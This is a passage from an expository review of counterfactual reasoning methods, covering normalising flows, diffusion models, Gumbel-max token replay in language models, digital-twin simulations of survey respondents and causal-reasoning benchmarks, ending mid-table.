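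To learn such a rule from data, Pawlowski and colleagues use a *normalising flow*, a chain of simple functions that can each run backwards. Flows need a great deal of computing for whole images, so for these they use an encoder that summarises the image in a few numbers and a decoder that redraws it. The redrawn image is usually blurry. They therefore take only the change from the decoder and add it to the original:

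new pixel = old pixel + (decoder's value after the change − decoder's value before it).

If a pixel has brightness 130, and the decoder gives 120 for the original thickness and 70 for the new one, the new pixel is 70 plus the original error of 10, or 80. Adding the error preserves details that the decoder missed.

They compared three models by adding 2 to each digit's thickness and measuring how far the pixels were from the correct image. The first model had no arrows, so it left the image unchanged, and its average error was 41.6. The second had arrows from thickness and brightness to the image but none between the two. It made the strokes thicker without making them brighter, and its error was 31.8. The full model also had an arrow from thickness to brightness, and its error was 17.6.

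Pawlowski and colleagues then applied the method to brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study. When they raised a person's age in the model, the fluid-filled cavities in the brain grew slightly and the brain shrank, while its pattern of folds stayed the same. These changes are plausible, but nobody knows what that person's scan would have shown at another age. The researchers suggest a second scan a few years later as an approximate check. This check has the same weakness as asking Ana about her letter the next morning.

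The method requires a correct causal diagram, a value for every variable and no unmeasured common causes. If a bad night made Ana both angrier and more willing to resign, her anger and her resignation would share a background factor. Xia and colleagues, in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022), note that it is unclear how to train reversible networks that share background factors.

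### Later flows and diffusion models

Later work has mostly changed the kind of network. *Harmonization with Flow-based Causal Inference* (2021) builds on Pawlowski and colleagues' method to make medical data from different sites comparable by estimating what a patient's data would have looked like at another site. *Causal normalizing flows* (2023) uses a single flow for all the variables instead of one for each.

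A *diffusion model*, the design behind many image generators, turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Some can also run the steps backwards without adding randomness, which recovers the noise behind a given image. In 2022, Pedro Sanchez and Sotirios Tsaftaris produced counterfactual images by running such a model backwards from the original image, then forwards again while steering it towards a different label. Better networks can make sharper images and recover the noise more exactly, but they don't reduce the need for causal assumptions.

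### Recombining parts instead of rerunning a case

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, use the word "counterfactual" for something different. They train one network to produce an object's shape, another its texture and a third the background. A fixed formula then combines the three:

image = mask × texture + (1 − mask) × background,

where the mask is 1 inside the object's shape and 0 outside it. If each network receives a different label, the result can be a mushroom with the texture of a barrel in front of a grey whale. With 1,000 labels for each of the three parts, there are a billion combinations.

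These images can help train image classifiers, which often rely on misleading clues. In one experiment, the colour of a digit almost always matched its value during training but was random during testing. A classifier trained only on the original images was right 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95.1 per cent for one also trained on recombined images.

But Sauer and Geiger draw new random numbers for each part of the image instead of inferring the background factors of an observed image. The result is a new image rather than a changed version of an old one. A similar system for employees could combine Ana's temperament with a calm mood and somebody else's finances. That might help test a personnel policy, but it would not tell us what Ana would have done.

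Sauer and Geiger also decide in advance what the parts of an image are. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) objects that this approach does not extend to cases where the number of factors is unknown, and that training a separate network for each aspect of an image soon takes too much computing. Sauer and Geiger say their division fails for scenes with several objects and for medical images, which have no clear foreground. A decision to resign would be even harder to divide into parts.

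### Why a perfect fit is not enough

In the digit experiment, the model that seemed to fit the data best gave worse counterfactuals than the full model. Pawlowski and colleagues measured fit by a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, where higher is better. The model without the arrow from thickness to brightness scored −5,526 and the full model −5,693, but the full model's counterfactual error was about half as large. Because these scores are lower bounds, the true order could be different. The score also depends mostly on the many pixels of each image, so a missing arrow between two numbers hardly affects it.

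A network that fits the data perfectly can still get counterfactuals wrong. Suppose we ask employees what bonus they would want for staying. Angry employees' answers are spread evenly between 0 and 20,000 euros, and calm employees' answers between 0 and 10,000. Ana is angry and asks for 15,000, which is more than 75 per cent of angry employees ask for. One network keeps everyone's rank the same in both moods, so it predicts that Ana would ask for 7,500 if she were calm. Another reverses the ranking when people are calm, so it predicts 2,500. Both networks reproduce the data exactly, including the results of any experiment that makes people calm.

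Both are also reversible, because in each mood every bonus corresponds to exactly one value of the background factor. In 2023, Arash Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues studied when such one-to-one mechanisms make counterfactuals identifiable. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) cites them among researchers who stress reversibility. The bonus example shows that reversibility alone is not enough. If we also assume no hidden common causes, and that a higher background factor always means a higher bonus in either mood, only the answer of 7,500 remains.

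When there are several background factors, fixing the direction of each is not enough to determine the counterfactuals. Suppose that one factor determines how slanted a digit is and another how rounded it is, and that both follow the same distribution. A network could swap the two roles whenever a digit is thin. The distribution of thin digits would stay the same, but a slanted thick digit would become a rounded thin one. A network that never swaps the roles would fit the data equally well and keep the digit slanted.

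Ana's decision to resign is harder in another way, because we can't infer the exact value of the background factor from a yes-or-no choice. We know from her resignation only that the value was below a threshold. If we assume monotonicity, we still get 0.5, but a neural network would add nothing to that answer.

Xia and colleagues propose a way to test whether the data and the diagram determine the counterfactual probability. They train one network to fit the data while making that probability as high as possible, and another to fit the data while making it as low as possible. If both networks give the same probability, it is identified. For Ana's firm, they should reach 0.5 and 0.25, so the probability is not identified. Training a single network would give one answer without showing that others fit the data equally well. The two-network search is useful because networks can represent very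 many possible causal systems, but training can stop before it reaches the highest or lowest probability.

### Rerunning a language model's reply

The background factors of a language model's reply are easier to find, because the computer running the model generates them. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program called a *sampler* uses random numbers to pick one. If we store those numbers, we can change the prompt, which is the text the model responds to, and reuse the same numbers.

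In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) generated counterfactual text with two small language models. One of them, Llama 3 8B-Instruct, wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model generate the rest again. When it used new random numbers, the story soon took a different course. When it reused the original ones, the story stayed almost the same until the captain reached the island, where she now wished for her lost love and got him back.

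They use a *Gumbel-max* sampler, which gives each token a score:

score = log(probability) + random number.

The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, and the model outputs the token with the highest score. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.

Suppose a model writes about Ana and has only two words to choose from. If the prompt describes her as angry, "resign" has a probability of 0.6 and "stay" 0.4. If it describes her as calm, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The model wrote "resign" for the angry Ana. Let D be the random number for "resign" minus the one for "stay". The model writes "resign" if

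- D > log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 when she is angry
- D > log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 when she is calm.

D is above −0.41 in 60 per cent of draws and above 0.85 in 30 per cent. Every draw above 0.85 is also above −0.41, so half (0.3/0.6) of the draws that gave "resign" for the angry Ana also give it for the calm Ana. If we draw new random numbers instead, the model writes "resign" for the calm Ana with a probability of 0.3, whatever it wrote for the angry Ana.

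If the model had written "stay" for the angry Ana, it would always write "stay" again, because that word has become more likely. This is an example of *counterfactual stability*, which means that a different word can replace the original only if its probability has risen by a larger factor, or fallen by a smaller one, than the original's. In a test with 2,000 questions, Chatzi and colleagues replaced one token in each reply and generated the rest again. Replies generated with the old random numbers stayed closer to the originals than those generated with new ones, as expected from the sampler's design.

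Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time and published it in 2025. They infer which random numbers could have produced an existing text, so they don't need a record of the originals. Many sets of numbers usually fit, so the result is a range of possible texts. They change the model itself as well as its prompt, for example by altering the model's internal numbers so that it writes about women instead of men.

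### Beckers's objection

Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), argues that all this is unnecessary. To find out what a model might have written in response to another prompt, we can just give it that prompt. He treats the choice of each token as truly random, so on his view the original reply gives no information about what the model would have written after a different prompt. Each token depends on all the text before it, so changing the prompt changes the conditions for every token in the reply. He proves that in his framework the counterfactual probabilities equal those of an ordinary new run with the changed prompt. In the example above, the counterfactual probability is therefore 0.3.

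The sampler on a real computer is not truly random. It uses a formula that may start from something like the time of day. Beckers points out that if we took this literally, what a model would have written could depend on whether we also imagine that it was Wednesday instead of Tuesday. He thinks nobody who asks about a language model means to ask about such details.

In his view, Gumbel-max sampling is a compromise without a clear justification. Using it means replacing the model's own sampler while assuming that the model stays the same. It also requires access to the sampler, which the companies behind the most popular models don't provide. Other samplers can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, as the three models of Ana's firm did.

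The choice of sampler can affect counterfactual probabilities even when the original word is no longer possible. In an example that Beckers takes from other researchers, a model has three possible outputs with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it produces the second. A change to the input makes the second output impossible and gives the first and third probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Drawing new random numbers gives those same counterfactual probabilities, whereas Gumbel-max sampling gives 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers sees no reason to prefer the Gumbel-max figures.

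He accepts that people sometimes want a result close to the original, for example when they like most of a text and want to change one detail. For this, he proposes ruling out any word that would violate counterfactual stability, then drawing a new word from the rest. His rule has a cost that shows up with "resign" and "stay":

| Probability of "resign" for the calm Ana | Gumbel-max | New random numbers | Beckers's stability rule |
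|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote "resign" (60 per cent of cases) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The model wrote "stay" (40 per cent of cases) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average over all cases | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

With the calm prompt, the model writes "resign" 30 per cent of the time, so the average should be 0.3, but under the stability rule it is 0.18. This makes the rule unsuitable for estimating how often something would have happened. His main proposal is not affected, because it uses new random numbers and no stability rule.

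Beckers's main objection seems right if we want to know how a model behaves, because the stored random numbers have no meaning apart from the sampler. Replaying them is still useful for comparing two prompts, because it removes some differences due only to chance. It also gives a correct answer about a particular run of a program that used that sampler.

### Agents that act

A language model that works as an *agent* chooses actions, and the same words can stand for different actions in different situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. If we replay the random numbers from the bear scene, the agent becomes more likely to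 pick option 2 again, and so to face the lion, even though it was cautious with the bear.

Pona and colleagues therefore keep the meaning of the action instead of its wording. They classify the original action, for example as cautious, estimate how that classification would carry over to the new situation, and favour actions that fit the estimate. In one experiment, they altered a model so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 4 per cent of cases with their method and in 40 per cent when they kept the random numbers used to choose each word.

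That is a large difference, but the researchers chose to preserve profession, so it mainly shows that the method works as designed. It does not show that the profession should have stayed the same. For Ana, we could preserve "resigns", "protects her dignity" or "does what her husband advises", and a calm Ana might act differently in each case.

An agent's surroundings also have background factors. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, consider an agent that sets up a mobile phone network at an operator's request and reports on the results. The operator may want to know what would have happened after a different request. The researchers replay the agent's random numbers but must infer conditions in the network, such as the traffic, from what happened the first time. They then run a simplified simulation of the network under those conditions.

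Their "real" network was a more detailed simulation, so they could run it again with the same random numbers and see the true answer. In 92 of 100 cases, another language model, GPT-4, judged their report closer to the truth than reports from two methods that ignored what happened in the first run. One of those methods even had access to the "real" network. This is good evidence that inferring the background factors helps when the simulation is reasonably accurate.

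Farzaneh and colleagues can also produce small sets of reports that, with high confidence, include an acceptable one at least as often as the operator requires. To set this up, they used 150 cases in which they knew the true counterfactual, but nobody has any such cases for people's choices.

### A counterfactual about the model or about Ana

Suppose we describe Ana's afternoon to a language model and it writes that she resigns. We then change "angry" to "calm" in the description and run the model again with the same random numbers. We learn about the model rather than Ana, because the random numbers came from a computer and have no connection with her savings, her pride or how she slept. If we draw new random numbers instead of reusing the old ones with Gumbel-max sampling, the probability that she resigns falls from 0.5 to 0.3, although nothing about Ana has changed.

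At her firm, the "same ranking" model also gave 0.5, for the same mathematical reason. But that model's assumption was about employees, so evidence about them could show it to be false. The language model's 0.5 follows from a programmer's choice of sampler, so no fact about employees could count against it.

Chatzi and colleagues want to find out how a language model represents the world, and they warn that its counterfactuals may not match people's understanding of causes. For example, few readers would think that a captain finds love because her name is Maeve.

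In another experiment, the researchers had language models invent people for a census, then changed each person's sex and replayed the rest of the generation. With Llama, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. Comparing the median incomes of the original men and women would not have revealed this, because they were equal. The result is useful evidence of bias in Llama, but it doesn't show what any real man would have earned as a woman.

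A network trained on brain scans is more closely connected to a real person than a language model is, because it starts from that person's own scan. A language model's information about Ana comes only from its training data and the prompt. Adding her mortgage and the old letter in her drafts to the prompt might change the probability of "resign" in the right direction. To check this, we would have to compare the model's probabilities with what real people in such situations do.

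## Can a language model predict a person's considered choice?

The simplest way to get an estimate from a language model is to ask for one. In *Alignment*, Oleg Trott proposed giving a very good text predictor the single goal, stated in plain English, of doing what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while", would have wanted. Trott expected a more capable model to follow this goal better because it would be better at working out the intended meaning. For Ana, we could describe the meeting and the e-mail, then ask the model what she would have done after a week's thought.

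A commenter replied that a text predictor would output the kind of text that follows such an instruction on the internet, rather than do what the instruction asks. If the prompt is the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", the text that follows will be fiction, and a more capable predictor will assign fiction a higher probability. Trott asked whether this meant that nobody can trust a model trained on the internet, since some of the internet is made up. The commenter answered that it depends on the subject. Most proofs online that there are infinitely many primes are correct, so a predictor will usually produce a correct one. Nobody knows how to build a working fusion power plant, so any blueprint for one online is wrong or fictional, and a good predictor will produce a wrong one.

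Ana's case falls between the examples of the primes and the power plant. Many people have written honestly about sleeping on a decision to resign, but nobody has observed what a person who resigned in anger would have done that same afternoon if they had been calm. Even honest accounts can mislead a predictor if the people who write them are unusual.

### Conditioning on words

At Ana's firm, 0.30 of the staff would resign if an intervention made everyone calm, because half are cautious (0.1 when calm) and half impulsive (0.5). Suppose that 80 per cent of the people who write "after a week's thought" are cautious, because cautious people more often take a week. If they are all calm by then, their resignation rate is

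0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

A predictor trained on their accounts should give 0.18 when the prompt contains that phrase. This is correct for the people who write such accounts, but we wanted to know what would happen if everyone took the week, including people who never would. The model *conditioned* on the phrase, meaning it used the phrase as evidence about the person, when we meant it as an intervention.

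Telling the model more about Ana only partly corrects this. Impulsive people are twice as likely as cautious ones to resign when angry, so her resignation lowers the probability that she is cautious from 0.8 to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.16), or 2/3. If we redraw the remaining chance, as in the "fresh chance" model, the probability that she resigns when calm is 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.23, compared with 0.37 without the misleading phrase.

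We could instead describe a delay that Ana did not choose. If the prompt says that the firm's mail system held her letter for a week because of a lottery, the week is no longer a sign of caution. A good predictor should then give 0.37, provided it treats the lottery as real and not as the start of a story about fate.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, suggest that such a predictor might work something like a Bayesian network with many hidden variables for the state of the world. The model would treat the prompt as an observation, infer which states of the world probably produced it, and predict what text those states would produce next. They compare the training data to the output of a camera. The model has to represent both the world and the process by which parts of it end up as text on the internet.

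A language model's estimate can be distorted if some people are more likely than others to write about their decisions. Suppose that half of the people who sleep on a resignation still resign, but those who change their minds are three times as likely to write about it. Only a quarter of the written accounts will then end in a resignation. A model that predicts these accounts perfectly will put the probability of resigning at 0.25 instead of 0.5.

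Hubinger and colleagues stress that we can condition such a model only on observations, not directly on facts. A prompt can contain the sentence "Ana was calm", but the model still has to infer what made someone write it. In their example, the model is given the observation that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it might infer that he went home to his family, but if it has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there was an earthquake. Similarly, a model given the sentence that Ana was calm after the meeting may backtrack and infer that the meeting went well, even if we wanted to keep the accusation and change only her mood.

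### Instruction training and reasoning

The commenter's argument was about a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. Companies train their assistants further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes answers that people rate highly more likely. An assistant is therefore less likely to continue a question about Ana as a short story. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether their description of a model as a predictor still fits models trained this way.

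However, the raters don't know what Ana would have done if she had been calm, so they can only reward answers that seem plausible to them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* adds that people usually rate an answer right after reading it, before they have checked it or acted on it. The training makes the model answer the question we asked, but the ratings are themselves hasty choices and contain little information about considered ones.

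Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. For Ana, a model could list what her resignation suggests about her, set her mood to calm and then work out what she would do. This would avoid the mistake with "after a week's thought" if the model detected it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if a model is still predicting text, its reasoning is only as good as that of the person whose text it predicts. Companies have since trained models by rewarding correct reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the result, but a computer can't check an answer about Ana this way.

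These arguments show how a model could go wrong but not how often it does. Researchers have measured how well models predict real people's answers, mostly in surveys and experiments that involve no special reflection.

### Simulations built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built a simulation of each of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey), took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money, such as dividing a sum with another player. They repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitates each person using their interview,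 survey answers or both, without seeing the answers it has to predict.

| Prediction | Survey answers correct | Average error in games (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.39 |
| Most common answer, or average choice in games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.29 |
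| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The best simulation with Claude covers about two thirds of the distance between the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers. This is more informative than dividing a simulation's accuracy by people's agreement with themselves, as researchers often do. The simulation scores 92 per cent on that measure (72.8/79.5), but always giving the most common answer scores 75 per cent without any information about the person. The simulation's result is still a considerable success, and it comes from knowing the individual, since demographics alone barely helped.

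Part of the success comes from questions close to what people had already said. The researchers removed questions that duplicated the interview, but they estimate that people had still stated the answer to about one question in ten and given clues to the answer for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work.

The games are more like Ana's decision, because people had to act and their choices had consequences. In the games, no simulation with Claude did clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The smaller trained model had a lower error, but it got there by giving nearly everyone the same answer. People's own choices were quite stable, so they were predictable in principle. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people value without showing how those values affect their behaviour when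 money or reputation is at stake.

The simulated players also came closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money, a pattern researchers call *hyper-rationality*. These are not necessarily the choices people would make after reflection, because someone who shares money with a stranger may be acting on a value she would keep after any amount of thought.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model that uses extensive information about one person to answer as that person would. The best-known public dataset for building them, Twin-2K-500, contains more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities and economic preferences. In their first test, the twins scored 71.7 per cent for accuracy, about 88 per cent of the score for people's consistency with their own answers. They reproduced only about half of the experimental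 effects found in people. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that the twins' answers also varied much less than people's.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. They measured accuracy as

1 − (average difference between person and twin) / (range of the scale).

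If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This makes high scores easy to get, so the comparison with simpler methods matters more than the score:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
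| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy over demographics by so little that the difference could be due to chance. They did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins distinguish between people who answered the same question. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. If Ana's twin were typical, we could learn little from it about how she differs from her colleagues.

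Park and colleagues' results look much better, for several possible reasons. Their participants gave long interviews as well as survey answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a newer model. When Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng and colleagues' comparisons, simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with a simulation that knew nothing about that person 64 per cent of the time. Simulations based only on demographics agreed more often with the uninformed simulation than with the real person. The questions also differed. The General Social Survey asks about opinions and circumstances that tend to come up in an interview, whereas many of the 19 studies put people in situations they had not described before. Since richer information didn't help Claude with the economic games either, the type of question probably explains much of the difference,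 and resigning after an insult is the unfamiliar type for most people.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 data to test whether twins could replace some of the human participants. They added a study of what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, where they expected personal information to be more useful. The twins could reproduce average effects but were little help in identifying who departed from the average. Newer models and more information about people improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of participants needed.

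Wang and colleagues explain that simulated answers can match the human average and still contain no information about any individual. This would happen if we took a set of simulated answers that matched the human ones perfectly overall and assigned them to people at random. Researchers can correct a twin that is always too optimistic by collecting some human answers and subtracting the difference, but this kind of correction can't add information about individuals that the predictions lack.

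### A model trained on choices

Researchers can also train a general model on many people's choices instead of telling it about one person. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur, published in 2025, by further training one of Meta's Llama models on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Wang and colleagues note that specialised models of this kind predict new participants better and can carry over to new experiments.

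Centaur usually predicts a participant's next choice from their earlier ones in the same experiment, which can show, for instance, that the person likes to gamble. We have no such series for Ana, who resigned once. Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, also doubt that Centaur decides the way people do. They found that it could recall far longer strings of digits than a person can. This doesn't matter for predictions about familiar tasks, but it matters more when we change a condition, such as a person's mood, because a model that relies on different processes from people's may respond differently.

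### Which life would you prefer?

Major decisions about how to live are closer to what most people mean by a considered choice. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues asked Americans to read two short life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described details such as work, family, income and age at death. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing any human results, so the model could not have read the answers. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

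Since each story was about equally likely to be chosen, we can convert their correlations into rates of agreement using the formula (1 + correlation) / 2. The two rows about true preferences follow from their estimates that people answer as if at random 30 per cent of the time and that, on average, 80 per cent of people truly prefer the more popular story in a pair.

| What we use to predict a person's choice | Agreement |
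|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The majority's true preference | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 74% |
| The person's own true preference | 85% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, which the researchers attribute partly to the model's steadier answers. They estimate that it chose the option most people preferred in 86 per cent of pairs when answering directly and 92 per cent when reasoning, though both estimates are uncertain by more than 10 percentage points. Its accuracy in predicting individual choices was therefore already close to the 71 per cent that anyone could achieve by knowing only what most people prefer. Reaching 85 per cent would require information about the individual.

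The researchers tried to supply that knowledge by giving the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they also included the person's answers to eight questions about their attitudes to work, money, risk and similar matters. Neither version meaningfully improved the results. The researchers say they cannot establish what specific individuals prefer.

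Reasoning improved the model's predictions of people's choices but made its trade-offs less like theirs. The income GPT-5.4 would give up for a longer life or an easier job was within 50 per cent of the human estimate when it answered directly, but differed from that estimate by 50 to 150 per cent when it reasoned first. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking parts of a story, whereas weighing income against years of life may depend more on feeling. This resembles Wilson's explanation of why students who listed their reasons chose posters they liked less.

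Abdel Haq and colleagues also suggest why a language model might sometimes be a better guide to people's preferences than their behaviour. Behaviour reflects temptation and inattention, while novels, obituaries and posts about career regret contain people's thoughts about which lives are good. A model trained on such writing might therefore have learned something about considered choices. But writers also flatter themselves and repeat conventional wisdom, and the researchers accept that the model may have copied people's biases. They propose testing this on decisions where the size of people's bias is already known. Their own study can't settle the question, because it scored the model against choices that people typically made in about two minutes.

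### Repeated answers and changed answers

Most of these studies score a model on whether it reproduces a person's answer. But when we estimate a considered choice, we often already have the person's first answer and want to know whether it would change. In Park and colleagues' survey, participants' first and second answers matched 79.5 per cent of the time, a higher rate than any simulation achieved. A method that always predicts the first answer, such as Ana's decision to resign, could therefore look accurate without ever identifying anyone who would reconsider.

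Suppose 100 people resign in anger and 60 of them still want to leave the next morning. If we predict that all of them will, we are right 60 times and miss every change of mind. If a model correctly predicts that 40 will change their minds but picks those 40 at random, it is right about 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 times. The model gets the group's proportions exactly right but predicts individuals less accurately than the crude rule. *Mind the Gaps* also notes that matching the spread of people's answers better can make single predictions less accurate.

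Park and colleagues' study provides some evidence about how simulations respond to changed conditions. Participants and simulations took part in five experiments, each comparing a treatment with a control. The simulations ranked the five effects well by size, with correlations above 0.9, but greatly exaggerated them. The median effect was 8.2 times too large for simulations based on demographics and 4.9 times too large for those based on interviews and surveys. If being calm changes people's willingness to resign only slightly, such a simulation might show a large change. Five experiments are too few to justify correcting for this by dividing every simulated effect by 4.9.

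Simulated conversations may also exaggerate how much people change their minds. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, a 2025 paper, describes pairs of simulated people who hold opposing preferences and are not very open to persuasion. A model of human behaviour predicts that they will disagree, but they reach agreement when they talk. If we simulate Ana discussing her letter with her husband, the simulated Ana may give in too easily, and we could mistake this for reflection.

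### The missing test

None of these studies predicts what particular people will choose after reflection and then checks the predictions against their actual choices. The 2018 study of quick and slow judgments came close, but most of its questions had correct answers and its slow judgments took only minutes. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* did not try to predict people's later ratings or treat either rating as the correct preference. Other researchers may have run such a test, but predicting survey answers well is not a substitute for it.

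A suitable test would use real decisions that people can still reverse, such as whether to resign, make a large purchase or send an angry message. Each person would make a first choice and describe their mood and reasons. Researchers would fix the conditions of reflection in advance, for instance one night without advice, and record the model's predictions before anyone reflects. The decisions should also be newer than the model's training data.

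We would then randomly assign half of the people to reflect and the other half to choose again straight away. Without the second group, we could not separate the effect of reflection from ordinary inconsistency. In the life-story study, 26 per cent of repeated choices differed from the first, although nobody had asked people to reconsider. If 35 per cent of choices changed after reflection and 26 per cent changed without it, reflection would have raised the rate by only 9 percentage points.

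The model should give a probability for each person instead of a yes or no, so that the researchers can use the *Brier score*, which is the mean squared error with each outcome counted as 1 or 0. If 40 per cent of people change their minds, predicting 0.4 for everyone gives

0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24.

A model has to score below 0.24 to show that its predictions capture any differences between individuals. If its predictions correlate with people's changes at 0.20, as the twins' answers did with people's answers, its lowest possible score is 0.24 × (1 − 0.2²), or about 0.23. A friend's prediction and a simple statistical model that uses the person's mood and first choice would also be useful comparisons.

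The researchers should also vary the prompt. In one version, the person decides to take a night to think, and in the other, a lottery imposes the night. The second prompt should give better predictions, since a lottery really did impose it. If the first prompt gives noticeably lower predicted resignation rates for the same people, the model is probably treating the wish to reflect as evidence that the person is cautious.

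Ana's firm could run most of this test with the mail system that holds letters overnight. The test would show how well a model predicts what people like Ana want the next morning. Nobody could run it for conditions no real person can be in, such as knowing everything about both careers. There may not even be a single answer for the model to predict in those conditions, since people may choose differently depending on how they gained that knowledge.

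## Do language models answer counterfactual questions correctly?

Nobody can check a language model's prediction of what Ana would choose if she were perfectly informed, but we can check its answers about invented systems whose rules we know. If it makes mistakes there, we have less reason to trust its predictions about her. Correct answers would be encouraging, although they don't show how the model produced them.

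### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a correct answer calculated from a known causal model, because graders might otherwise reward whatever sounds plausible. It also needs facts that the language model can't recall from its training data, and a question that requires abduction, the step of inferring background factors from what happened.

Many questions worded as counterfactuals don't require abduction. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, give a pair of word problems about Ravi, who orders six catering trays for an office lunch at $68 each. He gets 14 per cent off the trays and pays a service fee of $0.50 per tray, which makes $353.88. What would the total be if he had ordered 11 trays? We can ignore the original order and calculate

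11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = 648.78.

The other version leaves out the amount of the fee. After the discount, six trays cost 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88, so the remaining $3.00 of the original total must be fees, or $0.50 per tray. We can then calculate the price of 11 trays. The answer is the same, but we needed the original total as evidence about the hidden fee, much as we needed Ana's resignation as evidence about her temperament.

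### Early tests

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, one of the best-known tests of causal reasoning in language models, in 2023. A program generates questions from causal diagrams, turns them into short stories and calculates the answers, which are always yes or no. CLadder has about 10,000 questions from all three levels of Pearl's ladder. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that each question states the causal diagram and the numbers needed. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. In 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 52.2 per cent and GPT-4 62.0 per cent, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026).

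In one question of this kind, the rainy season brings rain and keeps the sprinkler off, and either rain or the sprinkler makes the ground wet. The model has to say whether the ground would be wet if it were the dry season instead. The answer is yes, because the sprinkler would be on. No variables are hidden, so the model only has to follow the rules forward from the new season.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, also from 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 familiar tasks with one rule changed. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base nine, where the digits stop at 8. GPT-4 did much worse with the unfamiliar rules, which suggests that it relied partly on having seen the usual versions of the tasks. But as Vashishtha and colleagues point out, changing the base is an intervention with no background factor to infer. GPT-4's mistakes therefore don't show whether it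 can infer such factors.

### Hiding a number in a program

Vashishtha and colleagues use short computer programs to supply the hidden factors. One program takes a visible number x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program returned 23 when x was 20. Then r must be 3, so the program would have returned 3 − 10 = −7 if x had been 10. For comparison, the researchers wrote interventional versions of their questions, which are the same except that they reveal r.

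Sometimes several hidden values fit what was observed, as with Ana's resignation. Suppose a program returns the remainder when r × x is divided by 6, where r is hidden, and it returned 4 when x was 2. Then r could be 2, 5 or 8, so if x had been 3, the result would have been 0 or 3. The strictest score, exact match, gives credit only for an answer that lists every possible result and no others.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and three models trained to reason at length before answering. They told the models not to run the code. These are some of the exact-match scores on the counterfactual questions, published in October 2025:

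| Model | Simple if-then rules | Longer if-then rules | Three hidden numbers | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
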